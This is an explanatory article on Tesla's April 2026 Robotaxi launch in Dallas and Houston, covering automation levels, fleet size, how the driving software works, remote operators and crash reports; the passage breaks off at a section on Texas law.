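# Tesla's robotaxi launch in Dallas and Houston, April 2026

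## What was Tesla Robotaxi before it reached Dallas and Houston?

Tesla Robotaxi is a ride-hailing service that Tesla operates with its own cars and driving software. Riders order a car through a phone app. The service opened in Austin, Texas, on June 22, 2025. On April 18, 2026, Tesla announced that it was extending the service to Dallas and Houston, using Model Y compact SUVs with nobody in the front seats. Until then, Tesla had offered rides without an employee on board only in Austin, and only in a minority of the cars there.

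In lowercase, "robotaxi" means any company's self-driving taxi. Tesla entered the business late. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began driverless rides around Phoenix in late 2018. Despite the name, who is driving in Tesla's service has depended on the city and the month, and in Austin on the particular car.

### Driver assistance and Level 4

American regulators and carmakers classify driving automation on a scale from the engineering society SAE International, which runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (all the driving, everywhere). For Tesla's cars, the question is whether they are Level 2 or Level 4. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed at the same time, but the person in the driver's seat is fully responsible and has to watch the road. *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety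 regulator, summarizes this as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 4, the software does all the driving within a limited service area and needs no human driver, which the chart summarizes as "system drives, you ride". SAE (2021) gives "local driverless taxi" as an example of Level 4 on its own chart, and adds that such a car may or may not have pedals and a steering wheel. Engineers call a system at Level 3 or above an automated driving system (ADS), and anything below that driver assistance.

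The driver of a car with a Level 2 system must be ready to take over at any moment, with or without a warning, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a safe place without a driver's help if a part fails or the car leaves the conditions the system can handle.

SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases the level of automation on the feature that is switched on and the role its designers gave the human, not on how well the software drives or what the human actually does. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on is negligent but is still the driver. By the same rule, a car can cross a whole city without anyone touching the wheel and remain at Level 2, because its maker designed it to need a human watching.

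Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the software that Tesla sells to car owners, is such a system. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes it as able to do the entire drive to a chosen destination while the driver supervises, and uses the informal label "L2++". Tesla (2025) told California's transport regulator that FSD "does not make a vehicle autonomous". The software switches off for the rest of the drive if the driver does not appear attentive enough. NHTSA tells car buyers that no vehicle on sale in the United States is "self-driving". It avoids the term because people too often misread it as a guide to how they should behave in today's cars.

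When Musk insisted in early 2025 that the Austin service would run without safety drivers, Fortune pointed out that this implied a leap to Level 4 automation, presumably with software that Tesla had not yet released. Musk said the cars would use an improved version of FSD.

### Austin, June 2025

The service opened on June 22 with a small fleet. *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee* (Condon, 2025) put it at 10 or 12 cars, while TechSpot (2025) put it at 10 to 20, all modified Model Ys. The cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, and the app offered rides only within a mapped zone, or geofence, in southern Austin. They avoided highways and complicated intersections, and Tesla warned that bad weather might stop them.

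Tesla chose the riders, mostly investors and social-media personalities who already liked the company, and many of them had travelled to Austin for the launch. Tesla published no first-day figures, but Fortune found a count of 112 rides and 499 miles, or about four and a half miles a ride, on a screen in a photograph of the command center. The service started two hours late. Some riders waited a long time, and one pair had to walk to find their car because it would not pick them up on the main road. Another rider's car began a left turn, swerved back and drove briefly in a lane for oncoming traffic. The reviews were still positive. Praise from riders Tesla had picked is weak evidence of how well the cars drove, and one known wrong-lane incident in 112 rides is also too little to judge by.

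Every car carried a safety monitor, a Tesla employee who could intervene and who sat in the front passenger seat at the launch. The driver's seat stayed empty, and Tesla barred riders from it, Smart Cities Dive reported. Other staff watched the cars remotely. Outsiders could not tell how much control the monitor had. Many livestreams showed the monitor gripping a handle on the right side of the seat, and Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* (2025) suggested, without confirmation, that emergency controls might be there.

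Electrek (2025), a news site on electric vehicles, thought one could argue that Tesla's Austin service was either Level 4 or Level 2 with the operator moved to the passenger seat. Under SAE's rule, the level depends on the job that Tesla designed for the monitor. The cars were at Level 4 if the system could get them out of trouble by itself and the monitor was an extra precaution. If the system needed the monitor to notice trouble, the monitor was the driver and the cars were at Level 2. In a February 2026 filing in California, Tesla (2026) described what it had run in Austin since June 2025 as "an autonomous rideshare service". Passengers could not check that, because an empty driver's seat and a smooth ride are compatible with both levels.

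### The Bay Area, July 2025

Less than six weeks later, on July 31, Tesla opened a second service in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the week before the launch, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state, said Tesla could not carry the public in a self-driving vehicle, with or without a driver aboard, according to Insurance Journal (2025). So Tesla put an employee at the wheel, using FSD (Supervised). This needed no self-driving permit because California law treats a car with a Level 2 system like FSD (Supervised) as an ordinary car with a human driver.

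*Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Bay Area with drivers* (Fuentes, 2025) reported that riders, at first by invitation only, ordered these cars through the same Robotaxi app. When they signed up, they learned that Tesla's Level 2 system would drive, though Tesla thought the driver should drive manually if a passenger asked. By its own count, Tesla had completed more than 40,000 rides in California by the end of October 2025, with FSD on for at least part of almost every ride.

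In a filing of January 30, 2026, Tesla (2026) told the regulator that it lacked the permits for autonomous rides in California and that every ride had a safety driver in the driver's seat. Electrek reported in March that a commission official had said on a podcast, "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service." The company held a charter permit, the kind limousine firms obtain.

### The first rides without a monitor

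In December 2025, Tesla began testing cars in Austin with nobody inside. On January 22, 2026, Musk announced that customers were now riding without a monitor. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that only "a few" cars in the fleet would run this way at first and that their share would rise, according to TTNews' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. Musk described the rides as randomly selected, so a customer in Austin might still get a car with an employee in the front.

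A car counts as driverless here if no employee rides in it, even if someone monitors it from elsewhere. For the first few days, staff in other cars followed the driverless ones around Austin, as Hurd reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*. Musk told investors on January 28 that Tesla had stopped using these chase cars a day or so earlier, according to Stock Alarm's transcript.

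Driverless rides were also scarce. Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that counts robotaxis largely from riders' reports, listed one driverless Tesla on January 22 and eight a month later, according to *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That* (Dnistran, 2026). Tesla told shareholders that it was removing monitors "on a limited basis", and Electrek wrote that some riders had looked for an unoccupied car and failed to find one. The tracker can miss cars, but probably not many, since it listed 39 when Tesla gave Texas an official figure of 42 in late May.

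### Austin in April 2026

By mid-April the Austin service area had grown from about 20 square miles at the launch to 244, and more than 40 cars were working in it. Axios reported in *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* that about a dozen of them were driverless. Spread evenly, that is one driverless car for every 20 square miles, an area the size of the original zone. The zone had grown about twelvefold and the fleet perhaps three- or fourfold, if Condon's figure for the first day is right, so there were fewer cars per square mile than at the launch.

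Axios wrote that most of the other cars had a safety driver "behind the wheel". This is hard to reconcile with the reports from June 2025, which agree that the employee sat in the front passenger seat. TTNews' *Tesla’s Modest Robotaxi Rollout Staged for Retail Investors*, another Bloomberg report, also put the employee there. Bloomberg's January account mentions only supervisors in the "front seats", which could mean either seat. Tesla may have moved its staff to the driver's seat in the intervening ten months, or Axios may have used "behind the wheel" as a stock phrase for any robotaxi with an employee in it.

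A person in the driver's seat can steer and brake normally, but a person in the passenger seat has no pedals and can barely reach the wheel. If Axios's report was correct, most of Austin's cars in April 2026 had someone in the driver's seat, like those in San Francisco.

### Counting the cars

In early 2026, Tesla's robotaxi fleet could be counted as 500 cars or as fewer than ten, depending on whether cars with an employee inside were included. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk gave the larger number on the January 28 earnings call, for Austin and San Francisco combined. Nearly all of those cars must have been in the Bay Area with a human driver, since Austin had only about 40 by April. The smaller number comes from the tracker. Six days before Musk's call, Bloomberg had called the Bay Area operation a taxi service and named Austin as the only city where Tesla offered Robotaxi rides.

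Part of the trouble is that Robotaxi is a brand name, which Tesla has used for cars with a driver, cars with a monitor and cars with neither. Waymo asked the California commission to stop companies from calling a Level 2 service "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla objected that state law already forbids misleading advertising and that the commission had no authority over those terms.

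"Driverless" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that nobody is in the driver's seat or, more strictly, that no employee is on board. The caption of the photograph at the top of Condon's launch-day article describes a "driverless Tesla robotaxi", but according to the article, Tesla had put a person in the passenger seat, so the caption is right only in the first sense. In the stricter sense, Tesla's passenger service had no driverless cars until January 2026. Dnistran's statement that Tesla "ditched the safety monitors for its Austin fleet" that month is also loosely worded, since by Axios' count most of the fleet still had an employee aboard in April.

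Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists the launch of "unsupervised Robotaxi rides" in Dallas and Houston among the company's achievements. "Unsupervised", Tesla's preferred word, means that no employee is in the car, and it distinguishes these rides from FSD (Supervised), where the driver must watch the road. People may still supervise the rides from outside the car. Tesla's Austin service had remote operators in that city, with more in the Bay Area as a backup. On the first "unsupervised" rides in January, some supervisors followed in another car.

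## What did Tesla launch on April 18, 2026?

Tesla's Robotaxi account announced the expansion on X on Saturday, April 18, writing "Robotaxi now rolling out in Dallas & Houston" with a cowboy emoji (quoted in Mahoning Matters, *Tesla Adds Two Unsupervised Robotaxi Cities as It Pushes Beyond EVs*, 2026). Musk reposted it with the words "Try Tesla Robotaxi in Dallas & Houston!" The post had over 25 million views by the time Dallas Innovates, a local business site, published *Tesla Launches Robotaxis in Dallas and Houston*.

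The Reuters report *Tesla Expands Full Robotaxi Service to Dallas, Houston* (Shah and Roy, 2026) describes two videos and two maps. The videos showed Model Ys driving in Dallas and Houston with both front seats empty, and the maps outlined the area in each city where Tesla would offer rides. TechCrunch's *Tesla brings its robotaxi service to Dallas and Houston* mentions only one video, 14 seconds long. Tesla may have posted the second one separately, since Particle News, a news summary site, describes a clip of the passenger's view and a follow-up line, "All by myself."

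Tesla did not say how many cars it was running or what a ride would cost. Electrek's *Tesla launches ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences* objected that the company had also not said whether employees would ride in the cars. Within days, FOX 4's *Tesla Robotaxi launches in Dallas* reported an introductory fare formula, which it attributed to Tesla's website. Tesla did not respond to questions from Axios about its Houston operation, and its report to shareholders the following week still gave no fleet size for either city.

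Tesla's Dallas service was running by April 19, when a resident named Chris Ramos was posting videos of his ride, although FOX 4 had told viewers that rides would start on Monday, April 20. A memo from an assistant city manager to the mayor and council also gives April 19 as the first day of service (Rastogi (2026), in *Launch of Tesla Robotaxi Services*). According to the memo, Tesla had told the city's transportation director about its plans and met with first responders before the launch, and it intended to cover all of Dallas over time.

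### The two service areas

Tesla's Houston service started in northwest Harris County, nearly 14 miles from downtown, according to Axios, which cited Robotaxi Tracker. The zone covered Jersey Village, Willowbrook and five and a half miles of FM 1960, a suburban highway. Residents could take local trips but could not ride downtown. Axios could not find out why Tesla had picked the suburbs. Waymo, which had reached Dallas and Houston in February, served the center of Houston.

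Tesla's initial Dallas zone ran from downtown north to Northwest Highway and included Uptown and the wealthy enclave of Highland Park, according to Dallas Innovates. The zone covered all of downtown according to Axios, but only parts of it according to a local radio station's report, Audacy's *Tesla quietly launches Robotaxi service in Dallas over the weekend* (2026).

Tesla's maps showed outlines without giving areas, so the published sizes are other people's estimates. Most estimates for Houston are close to 25 square miles. Axios gave 24, while Dnistran's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Just Went Live In Dallas And Houston* gave 25, also from Robotaxi Tracker. Electrek also reported 25, from users who had analyzed the maps. Rounding, or two people tracing the same outline slightly differently, could explain the one-square-mile gap. The blog FOMO Daily attributes a lower figure of about 20 to the Houston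 Chronicle, which may be a rougher estimate. When Tesla enlarged the zone in October, IT之家's *造型像火箭！* (2026), a Chinese technology report, put the new area at 254 square miles and the increase at 916%. This implies an original area of 25 square miles, although that figure may come from the same tracing.

Dnistran took a figure of 31 square miles for the Dallas zone from the tracker. Audacy reported 30 to 35 square miles, then 25 to 35 in a later article. It also placed the zone between the Dallas North Tollway and US 75, which conflicts with those figures. The two highways are at most about three miles apart, and Northwest Highway is about six miles from downtown, so the strip between the highways from downtown to Northwest Highway covers less than 20 square miles. The zone more likely extended past one of the highways than was much smaller than reported, because the tracker's figure came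 from the zone's outline.

Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026) put the zones at less than 10% of Dallas and less than 4% of Houston by area. These figures slightly overstate the coverage because the zones include land in Highland Park and Jersey Village, which are separate municipalities. Both zones were larger than Austin's original one, though Austin had opened with at least ten cars.

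### One or two cars in each city

On the launch weekend, Robotaxi Tracker listed one Tesla each in Dallas and Houston and 46 active ones in Austin, according to TechCrunch. By April 21, Axios reported two in Houston. EVwire (2026), an industry newsletter, wrote after Tesla's earnings call that people had spotted two in each city.

All of these numbers come from volunteers. Ethan McKanna, whom the podcast directory Poddtoppen names as the creator of Robotaxi Tracker, set up the site to follow real deployments. According to the site's *Methodology*, last updated a week before the launch, someone who sees a robotaxi signs in, enters its license plate and service area, and uploads at least one photograph. An administrator then checks the plate format and the photograph and looks for duplicates before adding the car. The site's main count covers cars that carry customers, with test cars in a separate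 category.

The tracker counts only cars that someone has photographed, and the site warns that it may "significantly undercount" a fleet. The risk is greatest in the first days of a service. Volunteers had been collecting plates in Austin for ten months, but they had none from Dallas or Houston at launch, and each new sighting had to wait for an administrator. The tracker's total came close to Tesla's figure in late May, but by then people had had five weeks to find the new cars. So the change from one car to two could mean that Tesla added a car that week, or that someone noticed a car that had been there since Saturday.

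The site can also calculate a minimum number of cars without relying on sightings. It checks the Tesla app's waiting times from fixed points around a service area and works out the fewest cars that could produce them. For example, if the app offers a car within three minutes at two points half an hour apart, there must be at least two cars. But in April the site collected waiting times only in Austin and the Bay Area, so it could not check the launch counts this way.

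Some independent evidence suggests that cars were very scarce. Ramos waited almost two hours for his, according to the Miami Herald. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Tesla rolls out robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston, without safety operators* that other customers waited more than 20 minutes before they could book. A service with one car stops whenever that car is busy or charging. If the tracker was right, nobody else in Dallas could get a Tesla during Ramos's 54-minute trip. The Miami Herald also reported that each car had logged fewer than ten rides, but that number is less informative because the tracker's log contains only rides that passengers choose to submit.

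Austin's count of 46 cars may also overstate how many were in service. In one of its calculations, the tracker treats a car as active until 30 days after its last sighting. If the 46 were counted the same way, some of them could have been off the road for weeks. Only about a dozen of Austin's cars were driverless, or one for every 20 square miles. Dallas and Houston started with one for every 25 to 31 square miles, and the second car in Houston made it about one for every 12 there. Relative to their area, the new cities did not have many fewer driverless cars than Austin, but they lacked the larger fleet of monitored cars that Austin riders could fall back on.

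### Was anyone in the front seats?

Tesla's videos show that its cars could drive on some streets in both cities with nobody in the front seats. They are weaker evidence of what customers would get, because Tesla chose the footage and customers in Austin could still get a car with an employee in it. Electrek guessed on the day of the announcement that the Dallas and Houston cars would probably have safety monitors too. Dnistran and Dallas Innovates both said this was unclear.

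Riders' accounts soon suggested otherwise. Torque News (2026) described a 2.25-mile trip through the Park Cities, the part of Dallas around Highland Park, in a car with nobody in the front seats. Alvarez wrote that videos from the new service confirmed this. There is less evidence from Houston. EVANNEX's *Tesla's Unsupervised Robotaxi service expands to two new Texas cities*, a post on a vendor's blog, includes what it calls the first video of an unsupervised ride there and the fare for a 4.13-mile trip.

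Many of these early riders, and some of the people writing about them, were Tesla enthusiasts. That could bias their opinions of how well the cars drove, but it is much less of a concern when a video shows whether a seat was empty. A problem on Ramos's ride also suggests that no employee was in the front seat. His car tried to drop him off 2.6 miles from his destination and kept circling a hotel, and a Tesla support agent asked him over a remote link whether he could change the destination on the screen. The agent would have had little reason to ask him if an employee in the front seat could have looked at the screen.

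A few days later, Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) called the rides "unsupervised" and listed both cities as "Ramping Unsupervised" in a table. The table alone would not prove much, because it gives Austin's mixed fleet the same status.

The small fleet makes the claim easier to test than in Austin, where a rider who gets an empty car learns almost nothing about the other 45. In Dallas, a few riders' videos could cover every car that anyone had found. No launch-week account from either city mentions an employee in the front of a car, so the service was very likely driverless from its first day in Dallas, and probably in Houston, where fewer riders left a record. Electrek guessed wrong about monitors, though it was right about what the announcement lacked.

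Alvarez noted that Dallas and Houston were the first cities where Tesla launched without a monitor in the car. Austin riders had waited seven months for the first cars without one. However, the videos can't confirm Alvarez's phrase "fully unsupervised", because they would not show remote staff.

### Four days before earnings

Tesla published its first-quarter results on April 22, four days after the launch. Joann Muller, Axios's transportation correspondent, called the timing "interesting" and had no doubt that Tesla wanted to show investors some progress on autonomy. Electrek wrote that without data on fleet size, mileage and safety, such launches were "closer to marketing events than milestones".

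Muller's reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly the launch's timing. Tesla had a motive. Shah and Roy wrote that much of its $1.3 trillion valuation depended on Musk's bet on artificial intelligence and robotics, and Musk had already missed his prediction that the robotaxis would be operating widely in several metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. The quarterly update includes Dallas and Houston among its highlights, even though the launch came after the quarter had ended. But it also includes the Dutch approval of FSD (Supervised), another April event, so Tesla was not making a special exception for the robotaxis. The earlier meetings with Dallas officials show that Tesla had prepared the launch, but it would have done that whether it picked the date for investors or because the cars were ready.

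Muller also called the rollout "pretty conservative" and thought Tesla had started with two cars in a small area because it still needed to perfect its software. This is consistent with her suspicion about the date, since two cars are enough for an announcement and limit what can go wrong if the software is not ready for more.

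## How do the cars drive with nobody in the front seats?

A neural network in the car's computer turns video from eight cameras into steering, acceleration and braking. Tesla employees don't drive the car remotely on an ordinary trip, but one can take over through a data link when the software gets stuck. Tesla's crash reports describe five times between July 2025 and August 2026 when a car hit something while an employee was driving it remotely.

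### From video to steering

Tesla's head of AI explained the system at a machine-learning conference in early 2026 (Elluswamy, 2026, *Ashok Elluswamy*). A neural network takes in 5-megapixel video from each camera, along with sound, navigation instructions and the car's own speed and steering. It also needs memory, because whose turn it is at a stop sign depends on who got there first. Elluswamy put 30 seconds of input at about two billion tokens, the small pieces into which the network divides its data. The network outputs two numbers, one for the steering angle and one for acceleration or braking. It updates them 36 times a second, so a car doing 40 mph travels about 20 inches between commands.

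Engineers call this design "end-to-end" because one network covers everything from the raw video to the controls. The older, modular design splits the job among separate programs. One finds the objects in the sensor data, another predicts where they will go, another plans a path, and the last converts the path into steering and pedal commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that engineers can debug or replace one module without touching the others. But each program passes on only a summary, such as a box marked "pedestrian", so the next program never gets the details left out. An end-to-end network has no such handovers. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy explained that during training, an error in the steering command leads to corrections all the way back to the layers that process the images.

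His favorite example is a puddle. A car might have one rule to avoid puddles and another to stay out of the oncoming lane. Which rule should take priority depends on whether another car is coming, and on whether the view is good enough to tell. Tesla trains the network on what human drivers did instead of writing a rule for every such combination. The FSD software in owners' cars has worked this way since version 12 in 2024, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code.

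Copying people works well in common situations but badly in rare ones, because there are few examples to copy. So developers usually add a second stage of training, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, in which the network trains on rare and dangerous situations and receives rewards for safe, smooth driving. Much of this can happen in simulation. Tesla's simulator is itself a neural network, which generates all eight camera views and changes them in response to the car's actions. Elluswamy said Tesla penalizes collisions in the simulator.

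Tesla also uses the simulator to rerun old mistakes with new software. In one case, FSD drove too close to a pedestrian walking a dog, and the human driver intervened. In the simulated version, a newer network steered farther away. The simulator left out a stop sign from the original scene, which Elluswamy considered unimportant for that test, though it might matter a lot in another. He called evaluation the hardest part of the problem.

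End-to-end networks are also hard to inspect. A network that takes in two billion tokens and outputs two numbers can learn to brake because of a coincidence in the training video and still appear to drive well. Tesla's engineers attach probes, which are extra outputs that show, for example, where the network places nearby vehicles in three dimensions. In the chipmaker NVIDIA's design, a conventional rule-based system runs beside the end-to-end network and takes over when confidence in the network drops.

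### How the robotaxi software differs from owners' FSD

The first Austin cars ran a separate version of Tesla's driving software. Notebookcheck reported in July 2025 that they had the same driving hardware as customers' cars, and that Tesla was preparing to merge the two versions. Musk had said much the same in June. He also mentioned a more advanced model that still needed a few months of work, with about four times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Electrek understood this larger model to be driving the robotaxis, but Musk described it as a separate project.

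Before the Austin launch, Musk said the robotaxis would be able to hear sirens, unlike the Model Ys then on sale, according to Fortune. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 14 of FSD later brought audio input to owners' cars, so this difference has probably disappeared.

The hardware also differs. Citing an insider, Not Tesla App's *Tesla's 'Project Halo' Revealed* reported that the robotaxis carry a second communications unit, which improves their GPS positioning and keeps them constantly connected to the support team. Customers' cars have one unit. If the insider was right, Musk's description of the first robotaxis as unmodified was true only of the driving hardware.

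*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article from November 2026, still described the robotaxi software as a modified version of FSD that was "presumably safer". People outside Tesla mostly don't know what the company modified. For that reason, and because a driver supervises FSD in owners' cars, its record there is a poor guide to the robotaxis.

### Cameras alone, or lidar and radar as well?

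Tesla's robotaxis have no lidar or radar. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and how fast an object is approaching. Waymo's cars have both, as well as cameras, and Waymo maps the streets in detail before it opens a service.

Elluswamy is sure that cameras are enough. People drive with their eyes, so he thinks the images must contain enough information, and the hard part is extracting it. He thinks the first self-driving cars, around 2008, needed other sensors only because the software of the time was too weak to extract that information.

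Cameras are also cheap. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the hardware in a Waymo car costs roughly ten times as much as the hardware in a comparable Tesla. The low cost lets Tesla put cameras in every car it sells, which helps it collect training data. Elluswamy estimates that the fleet can produce 500 years of driving data every day. Most of it is dull, so Tesla collects the unusual parts, such as a fire engine crossing the road. If Tesla added lidar to its robotaxis, almost none of this footage would come with matching lidar data.

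The argument for more sensors starts with distance, which software has to estimate from a camera's picture but lidar measures directly. Lidar also works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Low sun can wash out a camera's image but doesn't affect radar, which also copes better with rain. Sensors that fail in different conditions can compensate for one another, which is why the carmaker Rivian, which also trains its software end-to-end, combines 11 cameras with five radars and a lidar.

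Lidar advocates can also answer the point about human eyes by noting that people with good eyesight crash at night and when driving into the sun, and that a robotaxi company hopes to do better. Tesla can reply that its cameras cover every direction at once and never get distracted, and that lidar also has trouble in heavy rain. Nebot and Berrio Perez list bad weather as a problem for both companies' sensors.

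The cost argument against lidar is weaker for taxis than for private cars, because a taxi can earn fares all day to pay for it. Nebot and Berrio Perez accept that commercial fleets may be able to manage expensive sensors, which would be far less practical in consumer cars.

In September 2025 a Tesla in Austin turned into a parking lot and hit a metal chain across the entrance at 6 mph. In May 2026 another did the same in Dallas at 5 mph. McDee (2026), in *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report*, concluded that the cameras cannot reliably pick out thin barriers, but two collisions are not enough to establish that. If a person could find the chain in the recorded video, the cameras captured it and the network missed it, which would make this an AI problem, as Elluswamy maintains. If nobody could find it, the cameras were at fault, though a thin chain can also fall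 between a lidar's beams.

Tesla's driverless rides show that cameras are enough for many ordinary city trips. They are weaker evidence about bad weather, when lidar and radar should help most, because Tesla can keep the cars parked then.

### Rain and freeways

A month before the Austin launch, Musk discussed having the cars avoid certain intersections, according to Not Tesla App's *Musk Talks Robotaxi Details*. The service opened with that limit and with limits on driving on highways and in bad weather, all of which Level 4 allows. It is unclear whether rain still stops the driverless cars and, if so, how much rain it takes.

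The freeway limit was still in place after the Dallas and Houston launch. In July 2026, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reported that Tesla had yet to use higher-speed routes without supervision inside the car. That doesn't rule out trips on faster roads with an employee aboard, and it is unclear whether Tesla has since lifted the limit for driverless cars.

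Electrek linked the limit to the difficulty of remote driving, with good reason. A car that gets stuck on a quiet street can usually stop and wait for help, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, and a remote operator limited to 10 mph cannot get the car back up to traffic speed.

### What happens when a car gets stuck

SAE's J3016 standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the system information or advice while the system keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates.

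In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven self-driving companies whether their staff drove vehicles remotely or only assisted them. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows only assistance. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the trucks act on a suggestion only when they can do so safely. Waymo told the senator that it had never used remote driving. It had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, so they could have driven at most a few percent of the fleet at once.

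Tesla's letter to Markey, dated March 26, 2026, describes how remote operators help the cars. When the automated driving system or a rider requests help, the request enters a queue, and Tesla's software assigns it to an operator in Austin or Palo Alto. The operator can talk to the rider, advise the system, change the car's route or path, unlock the doors or reboot the computers. They can also "nudge" the car a short distance forward or backward at low speed. A nudge is hard to classify under SAE's scheme, because a person decides that the car should move but does not steer it continuously.

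If all of that fails, the operator may drive the car. Tesla calls this a last resort for rare cases. It avoids the wait for an employee or a first responder to reach the car. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, according to one part of the letter, or only when the car is stationary, according to another. Tesla's software first checks the connection and the car's condition, and then caps the speed at 10 mph.

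Waymo has something similar for emergencies. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to creep off the road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this only in training.

Delay is a weakness of remote driving over a cellular network, because the operator sees a slightly old picture and commands take time to reach the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels about 18 feet in that time at 40 mph but only about 4 feet at 9 mph, so Tesla's speed cap removes much of the danger, though a car can still hit a fence within 4 feet. Tesla did not tell the senator how long its own delay was.

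The same report also describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo had assured the senator that its system could reject bad suggestions, but the car followed this one.

### Five crashes with a remote driver

The first crash happened in Austin in July 2025. The car would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. The other crash happened in Austin in January 2026. A monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator took over and drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers.

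Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor "behind the wheel" in both cases. For the July 2025 case, this contradicts reports from the Austin launch, which put the monitor in the passenger seat. The passenger seat also fits the story better, because a monitor with a wheel and pedals could have driven past the obstacle instead of calling for help.

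The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, about a month after the service opened there. It became widely known only in July, when Electrek found it in the federal data. In its report to NHTSA, Tesla wrote that the Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road. While a remote operator was assisting, the car went onto a grassy slope and "made contact with a hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt, the airbags did not deploy, and the car did not need a tow.

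Waymo designed its unused 2-mph tool to get a car out of a lane on a fast road, where leaving it would be dangerous. Electrek thought this was "almost exactly the Houston scenario", but the Tesla in Houston was at the end of a residential street, where the operator had time to wait for someone who could walk around the car and find the stump.

Two more crashes followed in August, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*. In Dallas, a Model Y had stopped on a residential street between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV. A remote operator moved it forward and touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, an operator steering a car down an alley between a dumpster and a utility pole hit the dumpster at about 1 mph. Both cars were empty. The total was still five when Motorhead reviewed the data for crashes through the end of September.

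All five speeds are below Tesla's 10 mph cap. Delay may have contributed to the two faster crashes, but it probably didn't cause the Dallas one, because at 0.4 mph a car moves only about two inches in 300 milliseconds. Poor visibility is a likelier explanation for the slower crashes. An operator who relies on the car's cameras may have trouble judging a gap of a few inches, and could not have known about a stump hidden in the grass.

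The five crashes in Tesla's reports show that remote driving sometimes goes wrong, but not how often, because companies file these reports only after a crash. Lambert emphasized that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, but any that ended safely would not appear there. Tesla would have to publish its total number of takeovers for anyone to calculate the rate, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene.

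The count of five may also be too low. Tesla marked the driver as remote in only three of the reports. The first two became known because Tesla stopped redacting its written descriptions in May 2026. A crash that Tesla neither marked this way nor described clearly could still be missing from the count.

### Can a Level 4 car need a remote driver?

Motorhead argues that the five crashes cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4, because a Level 4 system must not rely on a human and Tesla's cars needed a human driver where the software failed. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, and by Motorhead's count none describes a remote operator driving. Tesla also reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, even though it wrote in its own descriptions that a person was driving. The label may mean only that the system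 had been on shortly before the crash.

The best reply is that a Level 4 car doesn't have to finish every trip, as long as it stops safely. In four of the five descriptions, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote operator took control. If the software had stopped the car safely on its own, it met the requirement, and the person who moved the car afterward was doing much the same job as a tow-truck driver. Tesla told Markey that it designed the system to drive safely without remote assistance in common and uncommon situations, and under J3016 the intended design determines the level. Motorhead concedes that the crashes do not disqualify Tesla from Level 4.

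The cars meet the definition of Level 4 if they can stop safely without help. Most of the evidence that they can comes from Tesla, which also certified its own cars as Level 4 in Texas. Stopping beside a concrete mixer on a residential street is probably safe enough, though it inconveniences everyone behind. The Austin alley case is harder to judge because Tesla's description does not explain why an operator was driving.

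The definition also sets no limit on how often a car may get stuck. A service that needed a remote driver on every tenth trip could qualify as Level 4, but it would need many operators, and Tesla would save much less by taking the driver out of the car. The clearest evidence against Level 4 would be a remote employee having to take over a moving car to prevent a crash. Tesla's stated rules do not allow that above 2 mph, and none of the five descriptions clearly reports it.

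## What permission did the service need, and who oversees it?

No government agency had to approve Tesla's driving software before the Dallas and Houston launch. Texas had allowed cars without a human driver since 2017. A 2025 law requires companies to get state authorization to operate them, but that requirement became binding on May 28, 2026, 40 days after Tesla's announcement. The cities had no power to refuse the service, and NHTSA, the federal regulator, generally checks vehicles after they are on the road.

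### The 2017 law

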